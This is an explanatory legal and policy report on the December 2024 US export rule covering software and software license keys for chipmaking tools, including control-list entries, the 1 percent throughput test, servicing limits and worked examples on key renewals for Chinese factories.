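# US export controls on software and software keys for chipmaking equipment

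## Background: software in chipmaking tools and the US export rules

The United States restricts exports to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips, along with some of the related software. A company needs a government export license to ship a restricted item to a given destination or customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. In December 2024, BIS widened them with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which put new controls on software for developing or producing chipmaking tools. In the same rule, BIS stated that a software key, the code or file that lets a licensed customer use software or hardware, needs the same authorization as the item it gives access to.

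Chinese factories already have thousands of American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and a ban on new sales does not remove them. But the machines still need repairs, spare parts, software fixes and in some cases a new software key from their makers. How much leverage this gives the US government depends on what the software does inside a tool and on the terms under which toolmakers supply it.

### What the tools do and what software they carry

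A chip factory builds circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon, the wafer. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine then projects light through a mask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern, onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etch tool cuts the pattern into the film beneath. Inspection tools check for defects, and metrology tools measure whether the lines have the right width and position. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. In TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), Shen Bo, China president of the Dutch lithography company ASML, counted more than a thousand steps in all, and a small deviation in any of them can be expensive.

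Five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for this equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP that draws on the companies' own sales data. ASML dominates lithography. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make deposition and etch tools, among other equipment. KLA, also American, specializes in inspection and measurement.

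The most advanced lithography machines in China are deep ultraviolet (DUV) "immersion" machines, which hold a layer of very pure water above the wafer to focus the light further. ASML has never delivered its newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. Chinese factories partly make up for this by multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures to get finer features than a single exposure allows. Multipatterning lets immersion machines reach the 7-nanometer generation of chips, as the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* explains. But it requires much more precise overlay, meaning how accurately one printed pattern lines up with the one beneath it. Keeping overlay steady depends heavily on software.

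For a long time, only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon could build immersion machines fit for mass production, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners*. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports that a state-owned Chinese company is now producing its first few, but five machines in 2026 would be less than 4 percent of ASML's yearly output. China therefore still relies mainly on imported machines.

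None of these tools can work without machine-control software, which moves the wafer, opens valves, sets power levels and corrects errors as they arise. Shen described lithography machines that process more than 300 wafers an hour and complete all the exposures on a wafer in little more than ten seconds, adjusting in real time. According to the AI Futures Project, an EUV machine has millions of lines of code.

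Process recipes sit on top of the control software. Each recipe lists the settings (gases, pressures, temperatures, times, light doses) that a tool follows for one step. A factory's engineers develop many of these recipes, often with the vendor's help. A factory that loses its vendor therefore keeps the recipes it has, though it may struggle to develop new ones.

Diagnostic software identifies why a tool has drifted or stopped. Vendors tightly restrict its use. Under Applied Materials' *Semiconductor Equipment, Parts and Service Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), the company keeps title to its "diagnostic modules", may lock them physically or with a password, and normally lets only its own personnel use them. It may also remove them from the customer's site when the contract ends.

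Some software runs on computers separate from the chipmaking machines. Computational lithography programs adjust the mask design and the light source in advance so that the pattern prints as intended. ASML sells such programs together with its lithography and metrology machines, as a system that uses measurements from finished wafers to correct the next exposures.

Toolmakers also sell improvements to machines that customers already own. An optional function may stay disabled until the vendor supplies a feature-unlock key. A field upgrade adds new software and sometimes new parts, and can raise a machine's output or improve its overlay accuracy. Tom's Hardware reported that service and upgrades accounted for €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in worldwide revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

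### How toolmakers license the software

A factory buys the machine but only licenses the software in it. A software license is a private contract that gives the vendor's permission to use a program, and it is unrelated to an export license. It can be perpetual or run for a fixed term. Applied Materials' terms make it perpetual unless the sales quotation names a duration.

KLA ties the software on its inspection tools to the individual machine. Under KLA's *Pre-Installed Software License Terms* (2019), the customer may load the program only into the working memory of the hardware on which KLA installed it. KLA can audit the customer's records and premises up to twice a year, on ten days' notice. The license ends automatically if the customer breaks its restrictions.

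KLA's *Standalone Software License Terms* (2019), a separate contract with a version for China, covers programs that run on ordinary computers. The default license allows one copy on one computer outside any shared network. A "node-locked" license works on one named workstation, while a "floating" license lets a set number of people use the program at once from different workstations. To move the program to another machine, the customer must give thirty days' written notice. KLA may add a license-management program, which involves keys, to monitor these limits and enforce them automatically. Under the Chinese text, licenses are perpetual unless KLA has specified a time limit in a signed document. If KLA sets a limit without giving a date, the license expires one year after delivery.

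The difference between a contractual right and a technical lock is important for export controls. KLA can end a software license by letter, which legally obliges the customer to stop using the program. The letter does not itself stop the machine, but an expired key can if the vendor has built the program to check for one. Published terms of sale are templates that an individual quotation can override, so they don't show how many tools in China would stop or lose functions without a renewed key. From the two companies' terms, I can conclude only that perpetual licenses appear to be the default.

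The software license in Applied Materials' contract covers "updates", which the company defines as bug fixes, error corrections and minor enhancements. Customers must buy major enhancements and significant new functions separately, and Applied Materials alone decides which category a change belongs to. The software warranty lasts ninety days, compared with twelve months for the machine, and factories usually pay for longer support through service contracts.

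A KLA customer that sells a tool must first delete the software, unless KLA confirms in writing that the new owner has signed its own software license and paid the fee. KLA's contract for China has the same condition. A Chinese factory that buys a used KLA tool therefore needs KLA's cooperation to run it lawfully, and KLA may need an export license before it can cooperate. Gray-market sellers may ignore the resale condition.

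Applied Materials' terms also address export controls. If the government refuses or withdraws an export license, the company is not liable for failing to deliver, but the buyer's payment obligations continue.

### How many foreign tools stand in China

No public source gives the size of the whole installed base, meaning all the chipmaking tools already installed in factories. The best figure covers only ASML. Shen told TMTPost that the company would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in China by the end of 2023. A figure of 600 DUV machines in China also circulated at the time, but it came from a mistranslation of Shen's statement about ASML's annual worldwide production capacity. Tom's Hardware later corrected the error in *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*.

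China's installed base has grown since. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China bought 29 percent of the lithography systems ASML sold in 2022, 44 percent in 2023 and 59 percent in 2024. Its share of immersion machines rose from 26 to 70 percent. ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, so roughly 250 went to China, and the total there probably passed 1,600 around the end of that year, without subtracting any retired machines. The AI Futures Project gives a much lower figure of about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the sales shares unless it counts only immersion machines.

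Only sales figures are available for etch, deposition and inspection tools. The five big toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in 2024, 39 percent of their revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022. These figures include services, and they measure purchases rather than the number of working machines. Chinese toolmakers held just 14 percent of their home market in 2023, so Chinese factories were buying most of their tools from abroad.

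American companies now build many of their chipmaking tools in Singapore and Malaysia, and Chinese customs data assign those tools to the country they ship from. The data therefore understate how much China buys from American companies. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain* found that China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking equipment from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025. Direct imports from the United States were only about $2 billion in 2025, yet Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 fiscal years.

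### How an exporter works through the US rules

An exporter first checks whether an item falls under US jurisdiction. US jurisdiction covers anything made in the United States or shipped from it, as well as foreign-made items whose American content exceeds a set share of their value. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts that share at 25 percent in most cases. "Foreign direct product" rules reach further and can cover items that companies abroad make with American technology, software or tools. In December 2024 BIS extended this approach to foreign chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with American equipment, though it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from some of these requirements.

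BIS gives each entry on its list of controlled items a code, such as 3B001. The 3 stands for electronics, and the letter gives the type of item (B for production equipment, D for software, E for technical know-how). The last three digits separate more sensitive items from less sensitive ones. Entries 3B001 and 3B002 include tools useful mainly for advanced-node chips, the logic and memory chips past the technical thresholds at which the strictest controls apply. Entries 3B993 and 3B994 cover equipment that works for both older and newer chips. The December 2024 rule added corresponding software entries, including 3D992.

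Whether that entry requires an export license then depends on the destination. The advanced tools in 3B001 and 3B002 require one for any customer in Macau or in an arms-embargoed destination, a group of countries that includes China. BIS reviews most of these license applications with a presumption of denial.

Last, the exporter has to know who will use the item and for what. Even ordinary equipment can require a license if it is going to a company on the Entity List, the US list of organizations subject to special export license requirements. A separate end-use control applies to factories that make advanced-node chips, whether or not they are on the list. When the House committee reported in 2025, the main unlisted example was the memory maker CXMT.

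In a case against Applied Materials, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that the company's Korean subsidiary had shipped, or tried to ship, about $126 million of equipment to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The equipment was subject to US rules even though it left from Korea. It fell under entry 3B991, which by itself would not normally keep a tool out of China, but it needed an export license because SMIC was on the Entity List.

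An export license requirement still allows some sales. By the House committee's count, one toolmaker filed 196 applications between January 2021 and December 2024 to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. BIS had listed SMIC on lenient terms, with a presumption of denial only for items uniquely needed to make chips of 10 nanometers and below.

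Rules that depend on the customer are also easier to get around than rules that cover a whole country. Many tools that serve a 7-nanometer line can plausibly serve a 28-nanometer line, and the exporter often has only the buyer's word for which line a tool will serve. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American suppliers. BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports and relies heavily on the exporters' own checks.

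### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS introduced most of these controls in two rounds. In October 2022 it restricted advanced computing chips and the equipment essential for making advanced-node chips, created two new foreign direct product rules for advanced computing and supercomputers, and limited the support Americans could give to advanced chip production in China. In October 2023 it added more types of equipment, moved the 2022 equipment controls into entries 3B001 and 3B002, and required a license to export those tools to Macau and all arms-embargoed destinations. It also adjusted the chip thresholds and extended the chip controls to more countries to make evasion harder.

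### Servicing by US persons

The 2022 limit on US persons matters most for machines already in place. Section 744.6 of the export regulations requires US persons, including US citizens, permanent residents and companies organized under US law, to have an export license to support the development or production of advanced-node chips in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP confirms that this support includes servicing equipment installed in a factory.

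Unlike most export controls, which apply to items, this one applies to people, so it can cover a repair that uses no American part or program. It can also cut off access to an American toolmaker's software, even without a rule on software. If only Applied Materials' own staff may normally use its diagnostic modules, a factory that loses the staff also loses the diagnostics.

The restriction has two large gaps. It does not cover factories that make only older chips, although the Entity List may still limit what an American company can send them. The Netherlands and Japan had not adopted a comparable limit on all services to restricted Chinese companies when the committee reported, so ASML and Tokyo Electron were freer than their American competitors to maintain the equipment they had sold.

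### Evidence on the effect of the December 2024 rule

Nobody has directly measured how the software and key provisions have affected Chinese chip production. On the day they took effect, BIS also tightened the equipment controls and added 140 companies to the Entity List, and the servicing restriction had already applied for two years. A change in a factory's output could come from any of these measures. Factories do not publish the output of individual tools, and the expiry dates of their software licenses are private. The available evidence is indirect: the legal texts, engineering data on what software adds to a tool, cases where suppliers withdrew support, the companies' own accounts and testimony, and enforcement and court records. The engineering data can show what a factory could lose without an upgrade, but not whether BIS's rule blocked the upgrade.

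## Which software the December 2024 rule controls

The December 2024 rule added three software entries to the control list: 3D992, 3D993 and 3D994. Each covers software for developing or producing a particular group of chipmaking tools. This means software for the toolmaker's work, not for making chips with the tools. A program that runs an etch tool in a Shanghai factory is classed as use software, which falls under an older entry, 3D002 or 3D991, or, for many tools, under no entry.

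3D992 and 3D993 also name a few programs that chip designers and chipmakers use themselves, such as design software and computational lithography.

| Entry | Software | Export license for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3D992 | Development or production software for the most advanced tools; design software for multi-chip packages | Needed for every customer |
| 3D993 | Development or production software for tools that also serve older chips; design software for multipatterning; computational lithography for DUV masks; software that speeds up listed lithography machines by more than 1 percent | Needed for companies with a "Footnote 5" mark on the Entity List, or where another customer or end-use rule applies |
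| 3D994 | Development or production software for certain ion implanters and metrology tools | As for 3D993 |
| 3D002 | Use software for tools in 3B001.a to .f and 3B002 | Needed for every customer |
| 3D991 | Development, production or use software for ordinary tools in 3B991 and 3B992 | Needed only where a customer or end-use rule applies |

### Software for designing and building tools

3D992 covers software for tools that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, are used only to make advanced-node chips or were designed specifically for them. These tools include EUV lithography machines, the most precise immersion lithography machines, and specified equipment for etching, depositing films, cleaning single wafers and inspecting EUV masks.

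Sections 742.4(a)(4) and 742.6(a)(6) of the export regulations require a license, on national security and regional stability grounds respectively, to export 3D992 software to Macau or any arms-embargoed destination, including China, whoever the customer is. BIS reviews applications under the policy for its end-use controls in section 744.23. If neither that section nor any other customer or end-use rule applies, BIS decides case by case. Software for two kinds of etch equipment needs a license worldwide. The China requirement does not cover "deemed exports", such as showing the software to a Chinese employee inside the United States.

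Entry 3D993 covers software for the equipment in entry 3B993. Because this equipment is also used to make older chips, BIS concluded that it did not warrant a nationwide license requirement or a presumption of denial. BIS moved several kinds of equipment from 3B001 to 3B993, including the less precise immersion lithography machines. It also added new kinds, such as inspection equipment that can find defects of 21 nanometers or less.

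For this software, section 742.6(a)(11) requires an export license only when the recipient is a company with a Footnote 5 designation on the Entity List. BIS gives this designation to companies that it believes support, or could support, advanced-node production in China. The designation can also bring foreign-made equipment under US rules. BIS states in the Entity List how it will review license applications for each designated company.

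3D994 has the same trigger. Its tools, listed in entry 3B994, are certain ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties, and optical metrology machines. A metrology machine for 300-millimeter wafers falls under 3B994 only if it contains software designed to measure non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips.

Section 744.23(a)(4) requires an export license for any item on the control list, including ordinary 3D991 software, that will help to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. This largely prevents American suppliers from sending 3D993 or 3D994 software to Chinese toolmakers that have no Footnote 5 mark, which section 742.6(a)(11) alone would allow. A temporary general license relaxes the requirement for Chinese suppliers that make parts or equipment at the direction of a company based in the United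 States or certain partner countries. The general license covers 3D994 and most of 3D993, but not 3D992.

### Design software and computational lithography

Chip designers increasingly combine several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Entry 3D992 covers design software for this work if it offers floor planning (deciding where each part goes) and can design or simulate the die and the package together. In explaining the rule, BIS described more capable software, which handles complex three-dimensional floorplans and runs advanced simulations to find weakened signals and electromagnetic interference. The entry itself does not require those simulations, so it can cover simpler packaging software than the explanation suggests. That software needs an export license for every customer in China.

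3D993 covers computational lithography software for DUV masks and design software for chips that use multipatterning. Before the rule, BIS controlled computational lithography software only for EUV. It argued that the DUV programs could bring the smallest printable features below 40 nanometers and handle the difficult task of splitting one layer's pattern across several masks, which multipatterning requires. BIS added that some of these programs act as a digital model of the factory and allow very precise tuning of the whole process.

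Suppose a vendor sells a computational lithography program for DUV masks. It needs an export license to supply the program to a Footnote 5 company. Under 3D993, it does not need one to supply a Chinese factory that has no Footnote 5 designation and makes 28-nanometer chips. If that factory also makes 14-nanometer chips, the end-use control in section 744.23 requires a license. For this purpose, BIS treats two physically connected buildings as one factory unless it has issued an opinion confirming that the building being supplied does not make advanced-node chips.

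Paragraph (a)(2)(iii) of section 744.23 covers chip design software and programs that simulate the physics of transistors and manufacturing steps (TCAD). A supplier needs an export license if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the software to design an advanced-node chip for production in Macau or an arms-embargoed destination. The paragraph applies to any such program under US jurisdiction, whatever its control list entry. BIS presented this as a clarification of the existing end-use control.

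An advanced-node chip, for this purpose, is any of the following:

- a logic chip at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors;
- a NAND flash memory chip with at least 128 layers;
- a DRAM chip with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter.

The paragraph applies based on where the chip will be made, not where its designer is located. It covers a firm in Singapore that plans to have a 7-nanometer chip made in Shanghai, but not a Chinese firm that will have the same chip made in Taiwan. Other controls may still apply to the Chinese firm. The rule is hard to apply to general-purpose design software because a customer may choose its manufacturer long after buying the program.

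### The 1 percent throughput test

The last item in 3D993 most directly targets machines a factory already owns. It covers software "designed or modified" to increase a listed lithography machine's wafer output per hour by more than 1 percent, "averaged over any time interval". For a lithography machine, or scanner, that processes 300 wafers an hour, 1 percent is three wafers an hour.

Two measurements determine which DUV scanners are listed. One is the smallest feature the machine can print, which must be 45 nanometers or less. The regulations define this as 0.25 times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. DUV immersion machines use light of 193 nanometers, so the aperture must be at least 0.25 × 193 ÷ 45, or about 1.07. A lens working in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so only immersion machines can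 meet the 45-nanometer limit at this wavelength.

The other measurement is "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how closely two patterns printed by the same machine line up. An immersion scanner with an overlay of 1.50 nanometers or better falls under 3B001.f.1, which also covers EUV machines. One with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometers falls under 3B993.f.1. The throughput test applies to software for both groups, but not to software for scanners with an overlay worse than 2.40 nanometers or for older machines without immersion.

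The words "designed or modified" make the vendor's purpose important, so an accidental gain in speed probably does not count. But read literally, the phrase about time intervals covers an update that reduces the scanner's downtime without changing its top speed, because the monthly average rises. The rule gives no baseline, so it is unclear whether a repair that restores lost speed counts as an increase, or whether a vendor must add up several updates that each add half a percent.

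BIS's only explanation for the item was that it closes a "potential workaround". BIS was presumably thinking of a factory that cannot buy more scanners and tries to get more out of the ones it has. The rule applies the same 1 percent test to hardware, in 3B993, and to technical know-how, in 3E993, so a vendor cannot avoid the control by supplying a new part or instructions instead of a program.

As with the rest of 3D993, the license requirement depends on the customer. 3D993 requires a license for the most precise scanners' throughput software only when the customer is a Footnote 5 company, even though the scanners themselves need one for any customer in China. The software may also count as use software for those scanners, and 3D002 would then require a license for every Chinese customer. BIS did not explain how the two entries interact. The less precise scanners avoid this overlap because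 3D002 does not cover software for 3B993 equipment.

The test does not cover software that improves only overlay, but such software can move the machine into another category. A scanner with an overlay of 2 nanometers belongs to 3B993, but if an update reduces the overlay to 1.4 nanometers, the scanner meets the definition of the most tightly controlled group. Under the rule, a request to service or upgrade a tool is also a "red flag" if a third party has altered the tool for a more advanced use that would normally need a license. The supplier must resolve the red flag before going ahead.

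### Software for running the tools

3D002 covers software specially designed for the "use" of equipment in 3B001.a to .f and 3B002. This equipment includes the most advanced lithography, etch and deposition tools. The export regulations define "use" as operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing an item. Exporting this software to any customer in China requires a license.

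The December 2024 rule rewrote entry 3D002. It removed a special license requirement for "use" software going to Macau and arms-embargoed destinations, and applied the ordinary national security requirement to the whole entry. BIS reasoned that the control agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multinational export control group, was broader anyway. That is true for lithography, etch and deposition, but the old requirement covered equipment through paragraph p of 3B001, while 3D002 now stops at paragraph f. Operating software for some advanced equipment, such as tools for coating wafers for EUV lithography (paragraph n) and single-wafer cleaning tools (paragraph p), therefore seems to be no longer on the list.

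There is a larger gap for the tools in 3B993 and 3B994. Their software entries, 3D993 and 3D994, cover software for development and production but, apart from the throughput item, not for use. 3D002 does not mention these tools. 3D991 covers use software, but chiefly for equipment in 3B991 and 3B992, which both exclude anything in 3B993 or 3B994. Ordinary operating software for these tools therefore appears to be unlisted. *The Commerce Control List*, in the government's online eCFR edition, designates unlisted items that are still subject to US export rules as EAR99.

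Until December 2024, the less precise immersion scanners were in 3B001.f.1, and their operating software needed an export license for China. When BIS moved the scanners to 3B993, it also took that software out of 3D002. BIS did not discuss this consequence in its explanation, so it is hard to tell whether the agency intended it, but it fits the agency's view that these tools did not justify nationwide controls.

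For most transactions, whether a license is required depends more on the customer and the type of chip it makes than on whether BIS calls a program production software or use software. An EAR99 program is still subject to the Entity List and the end-use controls, and a Chinese factory that is not on the Entity List and makes only older chips could generally receive even 3D993 software without a license. The distinction matters more where a rule applies only to items on the Commerce Control List, as section 744.23(a)(4) does for Chinese toolmakers.

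License exceptions let exporters ship certain controlled items without applying for permission. Section 740.2 rules out all of these exceptions except one for the US government when software for the listed advanced tools is going to Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This covers software in 3D002 and the three new entries. One of the excluded exceptions, TSU, lets suppliers of other products send operating software and bug fixes, and BIS kept it available for listed AI chips. A toolmaker sending a 3D002 bug fix to China needs a license that covers it.

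### The Restricted Fabrication Facility exception

The rule also created License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility, a narrow exception for factories on the Entity List that do not currently make advanced-node chips. It lets suppliers send these factories equipment and related items for older chips, but only if the factory's Entity List entry refers to the exception. One company qualified when the rule came out.

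The exception excludes all software in 3D992, 3D993 and 3D994, along with the tools in 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 and 3B994. It also does not override license requirements based on the destination, so 3D002 software still needs a license.

Suppliers may send other items, but the factory may not use them to operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish the listed advanced tools or anything in 3B993 or 3B994. This restriction covers the operating software that seems to be missing from the control list. For example, a supplier could not use the exception to send an EAR99 update for one of the factory's less precise immersion scanners, even though the update is an eligible item.

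BIS's explanation appears to limit the restriction to tools delivered before December 5, 2024, though its sentence on this point is incomplete. The binding text, section 740.26(c)(1), has no date, so it applies both to tools the factory already had on that day and to tools that arrive later.

Suppliers must also notify BIS 45 days before each shipment, giving the price and a description of the items, and report the installation of equipment within 30 days. Every February they must confirm that the equipment is not making advanced-node chips, and keep doing so for at least five years after they last service it. A supplier that learns the factory has switched to advanced-node production must tell BIS within one business day.

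### Compliance dates and later amendments

The rule, including its provision on software keys, took effect on December 2, 2024, but exporters had until December 31 to comply with the new software entries and the changes to 3D002. Newly restricted items already aboard a carrier on January 6, 2025 could continue under the old rules if they arrived by February 3. This grace period was of little use for software, which vendors can deliver by download.

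The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued several related rules since the December 2024 rule, mostly about chips. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published that January, also contained "amendments and clarifications", so it may have made small changes to the December wording. A year later, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviews exports of certain semiconductors, but it did not amend part 774 of the regulations, which contains the control list.

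The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It restricts chip exports to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and adds license requirements for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It amends part 774, but its summary lists no change to 3D992, 3D993 or 3D994. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise lists only changes to the rules on chips, data centers and chip manufacturing services, and the repeal of an earlier rule on AI exports.

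Under the December 2024 text, the temporary general license for Chinese suppliers working for foreign toolmakers expires on December 31, 2026. Unless BIS has extended it, American companies will then need individual licenses to send those suppliers the 3D993 and 3D994 software it covers.

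## How the rule treats software keys, renewals and feature unlocks

A factory may have a program on its tool and still need a software key to run it. The export regulations had no general provision on such keys until December 2024, when BIS added paragraph (b) to section 734.19. This paragraph treats a key the same way as the software or hardware it gives access to, even if the key only renews access the customer already had. The paragraph does not apply to feature-unlock keys, which switch on a dormant function in an item already in use.

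### The law before December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Transfer of access information* (2016), the original version of Section 734.19, covered only "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys that open encrypted technology or software. If an exporter needed a license to transfer a program or technical document, it also needed one to transfer the password if it knew that the password would release the contents without the required authorization. For example, someone who had put an encrypted tool design on a foreign server could not avoid the controls by sending the password separately.

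A software license key usually lets a customer start or keep running a program, often one the customer already has in unencrypted form. The key does not reveal any secret design or code. In the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the old section had not addressed keys that give access but do not count as access information.

Earlier official guidance on license keys dealt mainly with encryption functions that a customer could switch on after buying a product. It did not settle whether a vendor could renew the license for an ordinary program after the customer came under export controls.

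### What paragraph (b) requires

Paragraph (b) covers keys that let a customer use software or hardware, and keys that renew an existing software license. A key for software is classified under the same control list entry as the software it unlocks. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a key for hardware is classified under the corresponding software entry. In the agency's example, a key for encryption hardware in entry 5A992 is classified under 5D992.

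Under paragraph (b), a vendor that needs an export license to send a customer software or hardware also needs one to send the key. The older provision on passwords applies only if the sender knows that sending the password will cause an unauthorized release. Paragraph (b) has no such condition, so a vendor whose billing system renews keys automatically still has to check who receives them.

BIS illustrated this with a company on the Entity List. If 5D992 software needs an export license for that company, so does the key, even if the company has used the software before and only wants to keep using it. The rule therefore affects machines and software already in China when their keys come up for renewal.

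An export license for software or hardware also covers its key, so a vendor with a license does not have to apply again for every renewal. According to BIS's explanation of the rule, the license can exclude keys or require a separate authorization for them. Its coverage ends when it expires, and it covers use of the software or hardware but not upgrades. The binding text of paragraph (b) contains only the general principle that the authorization for an item applies to its key.

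Paragraph (b) also covers items that needed no export license when the customer bought them. If BIS later imposes a license requirement, for instance by adding the customer to the Entity List, that requirement applies to "subsequent" exports, reexports and transfers of the item and its key. The paragraph does not cancel a key that the vendor sent before the change.

The rule covers a transfer within China only if the end user or the end use changes. A factory therefore does not normally make a new transfer each time its own license server issues a floating license to one of its engineers. But a Chinese company does make a transfer if it passes its key to another Chinese company, even though nothing crosses a border.

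Exporters had to comply immediately, three days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register. The new software entries did not apply until four weeks later, so in the meantime vendors had to match their keys to classifications that were about to change.

### Keys that unlock dormant functions

Note 2 to paragraph (b) excludes keys that "unlock dormant functionality in an item". BIS had in mind a customer that already has a working item and wants to buy additional features. Summaries that describe the rule as a control on feature unlocks are therefore wrong, but the mistake is easy to make because BIS also used the word "unlock" for ordinary keys that make a whole program or machine usable.

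WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* and Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* both explain the rule on keys but omit the exception in Note 2. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes keys that "allow access to certain information", which fits passwords better than license keys. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* correctly says that the rule does not apply to keys for dormant functions, but that these keys may change the item's classification.

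An added feature can bring an uncontrolled item onto the control list, or move an item from the light anti-terrorism controls to the stricter national security controls. BIS left such cases to its existing policies. It said these policies "vary by category" but did not list them.

The most detailed published policies concern encryption. The US government's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) put products with "dormant cryptography" under export controls, along with the software or components that enabled it. The regulations later released from control products whose encryption a customer could not use without "cryptographic activation". According to its *Encryption FAQs* (2017), the Bureau of Industry and Security then moved this release into the main text of entry 5A002 without changing the release's scope.

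Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation*, a product that needs a license key for its encryption stays outside 5A002.a until someone activates the encryption, after which the encryption controls apply. The manufacturer must use a secure mechanism that ties the activation to a single unit or customer. Otherwise, the product can come under the controls from the start.

Export controls can also apply to the activation software itself. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security counts software and components that activate encryption in network equipment as "network infrastructure", like the equipment itself. Cisco offers a separate "Export Control Key for High Security" for the cryptographic functions of its network switches.

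High-speed cameras come under a different policy. The control list includes software specially designed to "enhance or release" a camera's performance to meet the thresholds of entry 6A203 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the controls by shipping a slowed-down camera and later sending the software that restores its speed.

BIS identified no equivalent policy for chipmaking tools. The nearest provision is the 1 percent throughput test in 3D993. It clearly can cover a new program that speeds up a lithography machine, but it may not cover a short code that switches on a faster mode already in the machine's software. The export regulations define software as programs, and such a code may not be one. The lithography item also lacks the word "release", which appears in the camera entry and makes that entry easier to apply to an unlock.

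Note 2 is an exception only to paragraph (b). The Entity List, the end-use controls and the restriction on US persons still apply to a vendor that sells a dormant function. The vendor also has to work out which entry the tool will fall under once the function is on.

### Example: a tool with a yearly software license

Suppose an American company sold a deposition tool to a Chinese factory in early 2022. The tool fell under 3B991 and its operating software under 3D991. The factory made only older chips and was not on the Entity List, so the sale needed no export license. The software license lasts one year, and the tool checks for a valid key. Perpetual software licenses appear to be the default, but the rule has the greatest effect on licenses that expire, like this one.

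In 2025 the vendor sends another yearly key, and neither the factory nor the tool has changed. The key falls under 3D991 like the software, and the vendor still needs no export license. But it has to check that the law has not changed. If BIS had moved this kind of tool into 3B001.d in October 2023, the operating software would have moved to 3D002, and the next key would need an export license. WilmerHale therefore advises companies to assess each annual renewal as if they were exporting the software again.

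Suppose BIS adds the factory to the Entity List in March, and the factory's current key runs until December. Paragraph (b) does not stop the factory from using that key, but the vendor needs an export license to send a renewal key. If BIS refuses the license, the tool may stop or lose functions in December, depending on how the vendor built the software. If the software is under US jurisdiction, sending the key from a subsidiary in Singapore also requires a license, because the paragraph covers reexports.

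WilmerHale warns that vendors may also need to deactivate a customer's access when the controls change or the original export license expires. Paragraph (b) does not expressly require this. The warning is more persuasive for software that regularly contacts the vendor's server for permission to run, because each approval could count as a new key. A vendor that left the server on after the factory was listed could then be sending keys without an export license.

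**A dormant option.** The factory, still unlisted, pays to unlock a function that lets the tool deposit a more demanding film. Note 2 excludes the key from paragraph (b). If the tool remains in 3B991 with the function on, the vendor needs no export license. If the function gives the tool the characteristics of a 3B001 tool, it is unclear whether the vendor needs one. The tool does not cross a border, but the vendor's key turns it into a controlled tool. Under the encryption policy, a product becomes controlled on activation, so a cautious vendor would ask BIS before sending the key.

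A software update is a new export, whether or not it comes with a key. The vendor can send a 3D991 bug fix to the unlisted factory without an export license, but needs one after BIS lists the factory. A license for the original sale may not cover the fix, because BIS excluded "upgrades" from such licenses. BIS did not define "upgrades" and may not distinguish fixes from new functions the way Applied Materials' contract does. A vendor applying for a license would therefore do well to name future fixes in the application. If the updated program needs its own key, the key has the same classification as the updated program.

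If the factory bought a perpetual software license and never needs another key, it can keep running the software after it is added to the Entity List, because there is no new key for BIS to refuse under paragraph (b). The factory may still lose parts, service and updates. It could also need a new key if the vendor tied the software license to a computer that later breaks down. Selling the tool to another Chinese company is a transfer to a new end user, so the tool, its software and its key may all need an export license.

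The length of the software license therefore determines how soon the rule can affect the factory. A factory that expects to be added to the Entity List has good reason to buy a perpetual license, or a key that lasts several years, before that happens.

### Which software entry a tool's key belongs to

A key for an ordinary tool is easy to classify because a single entry, 3D991, covers all the tool's software. Software for an advanced tool in 3B001 is split between entries, and BIS's only hardware example, in which a key for 5A992 hardware is classified under 5D992, does not show which of those entries applies to the key.

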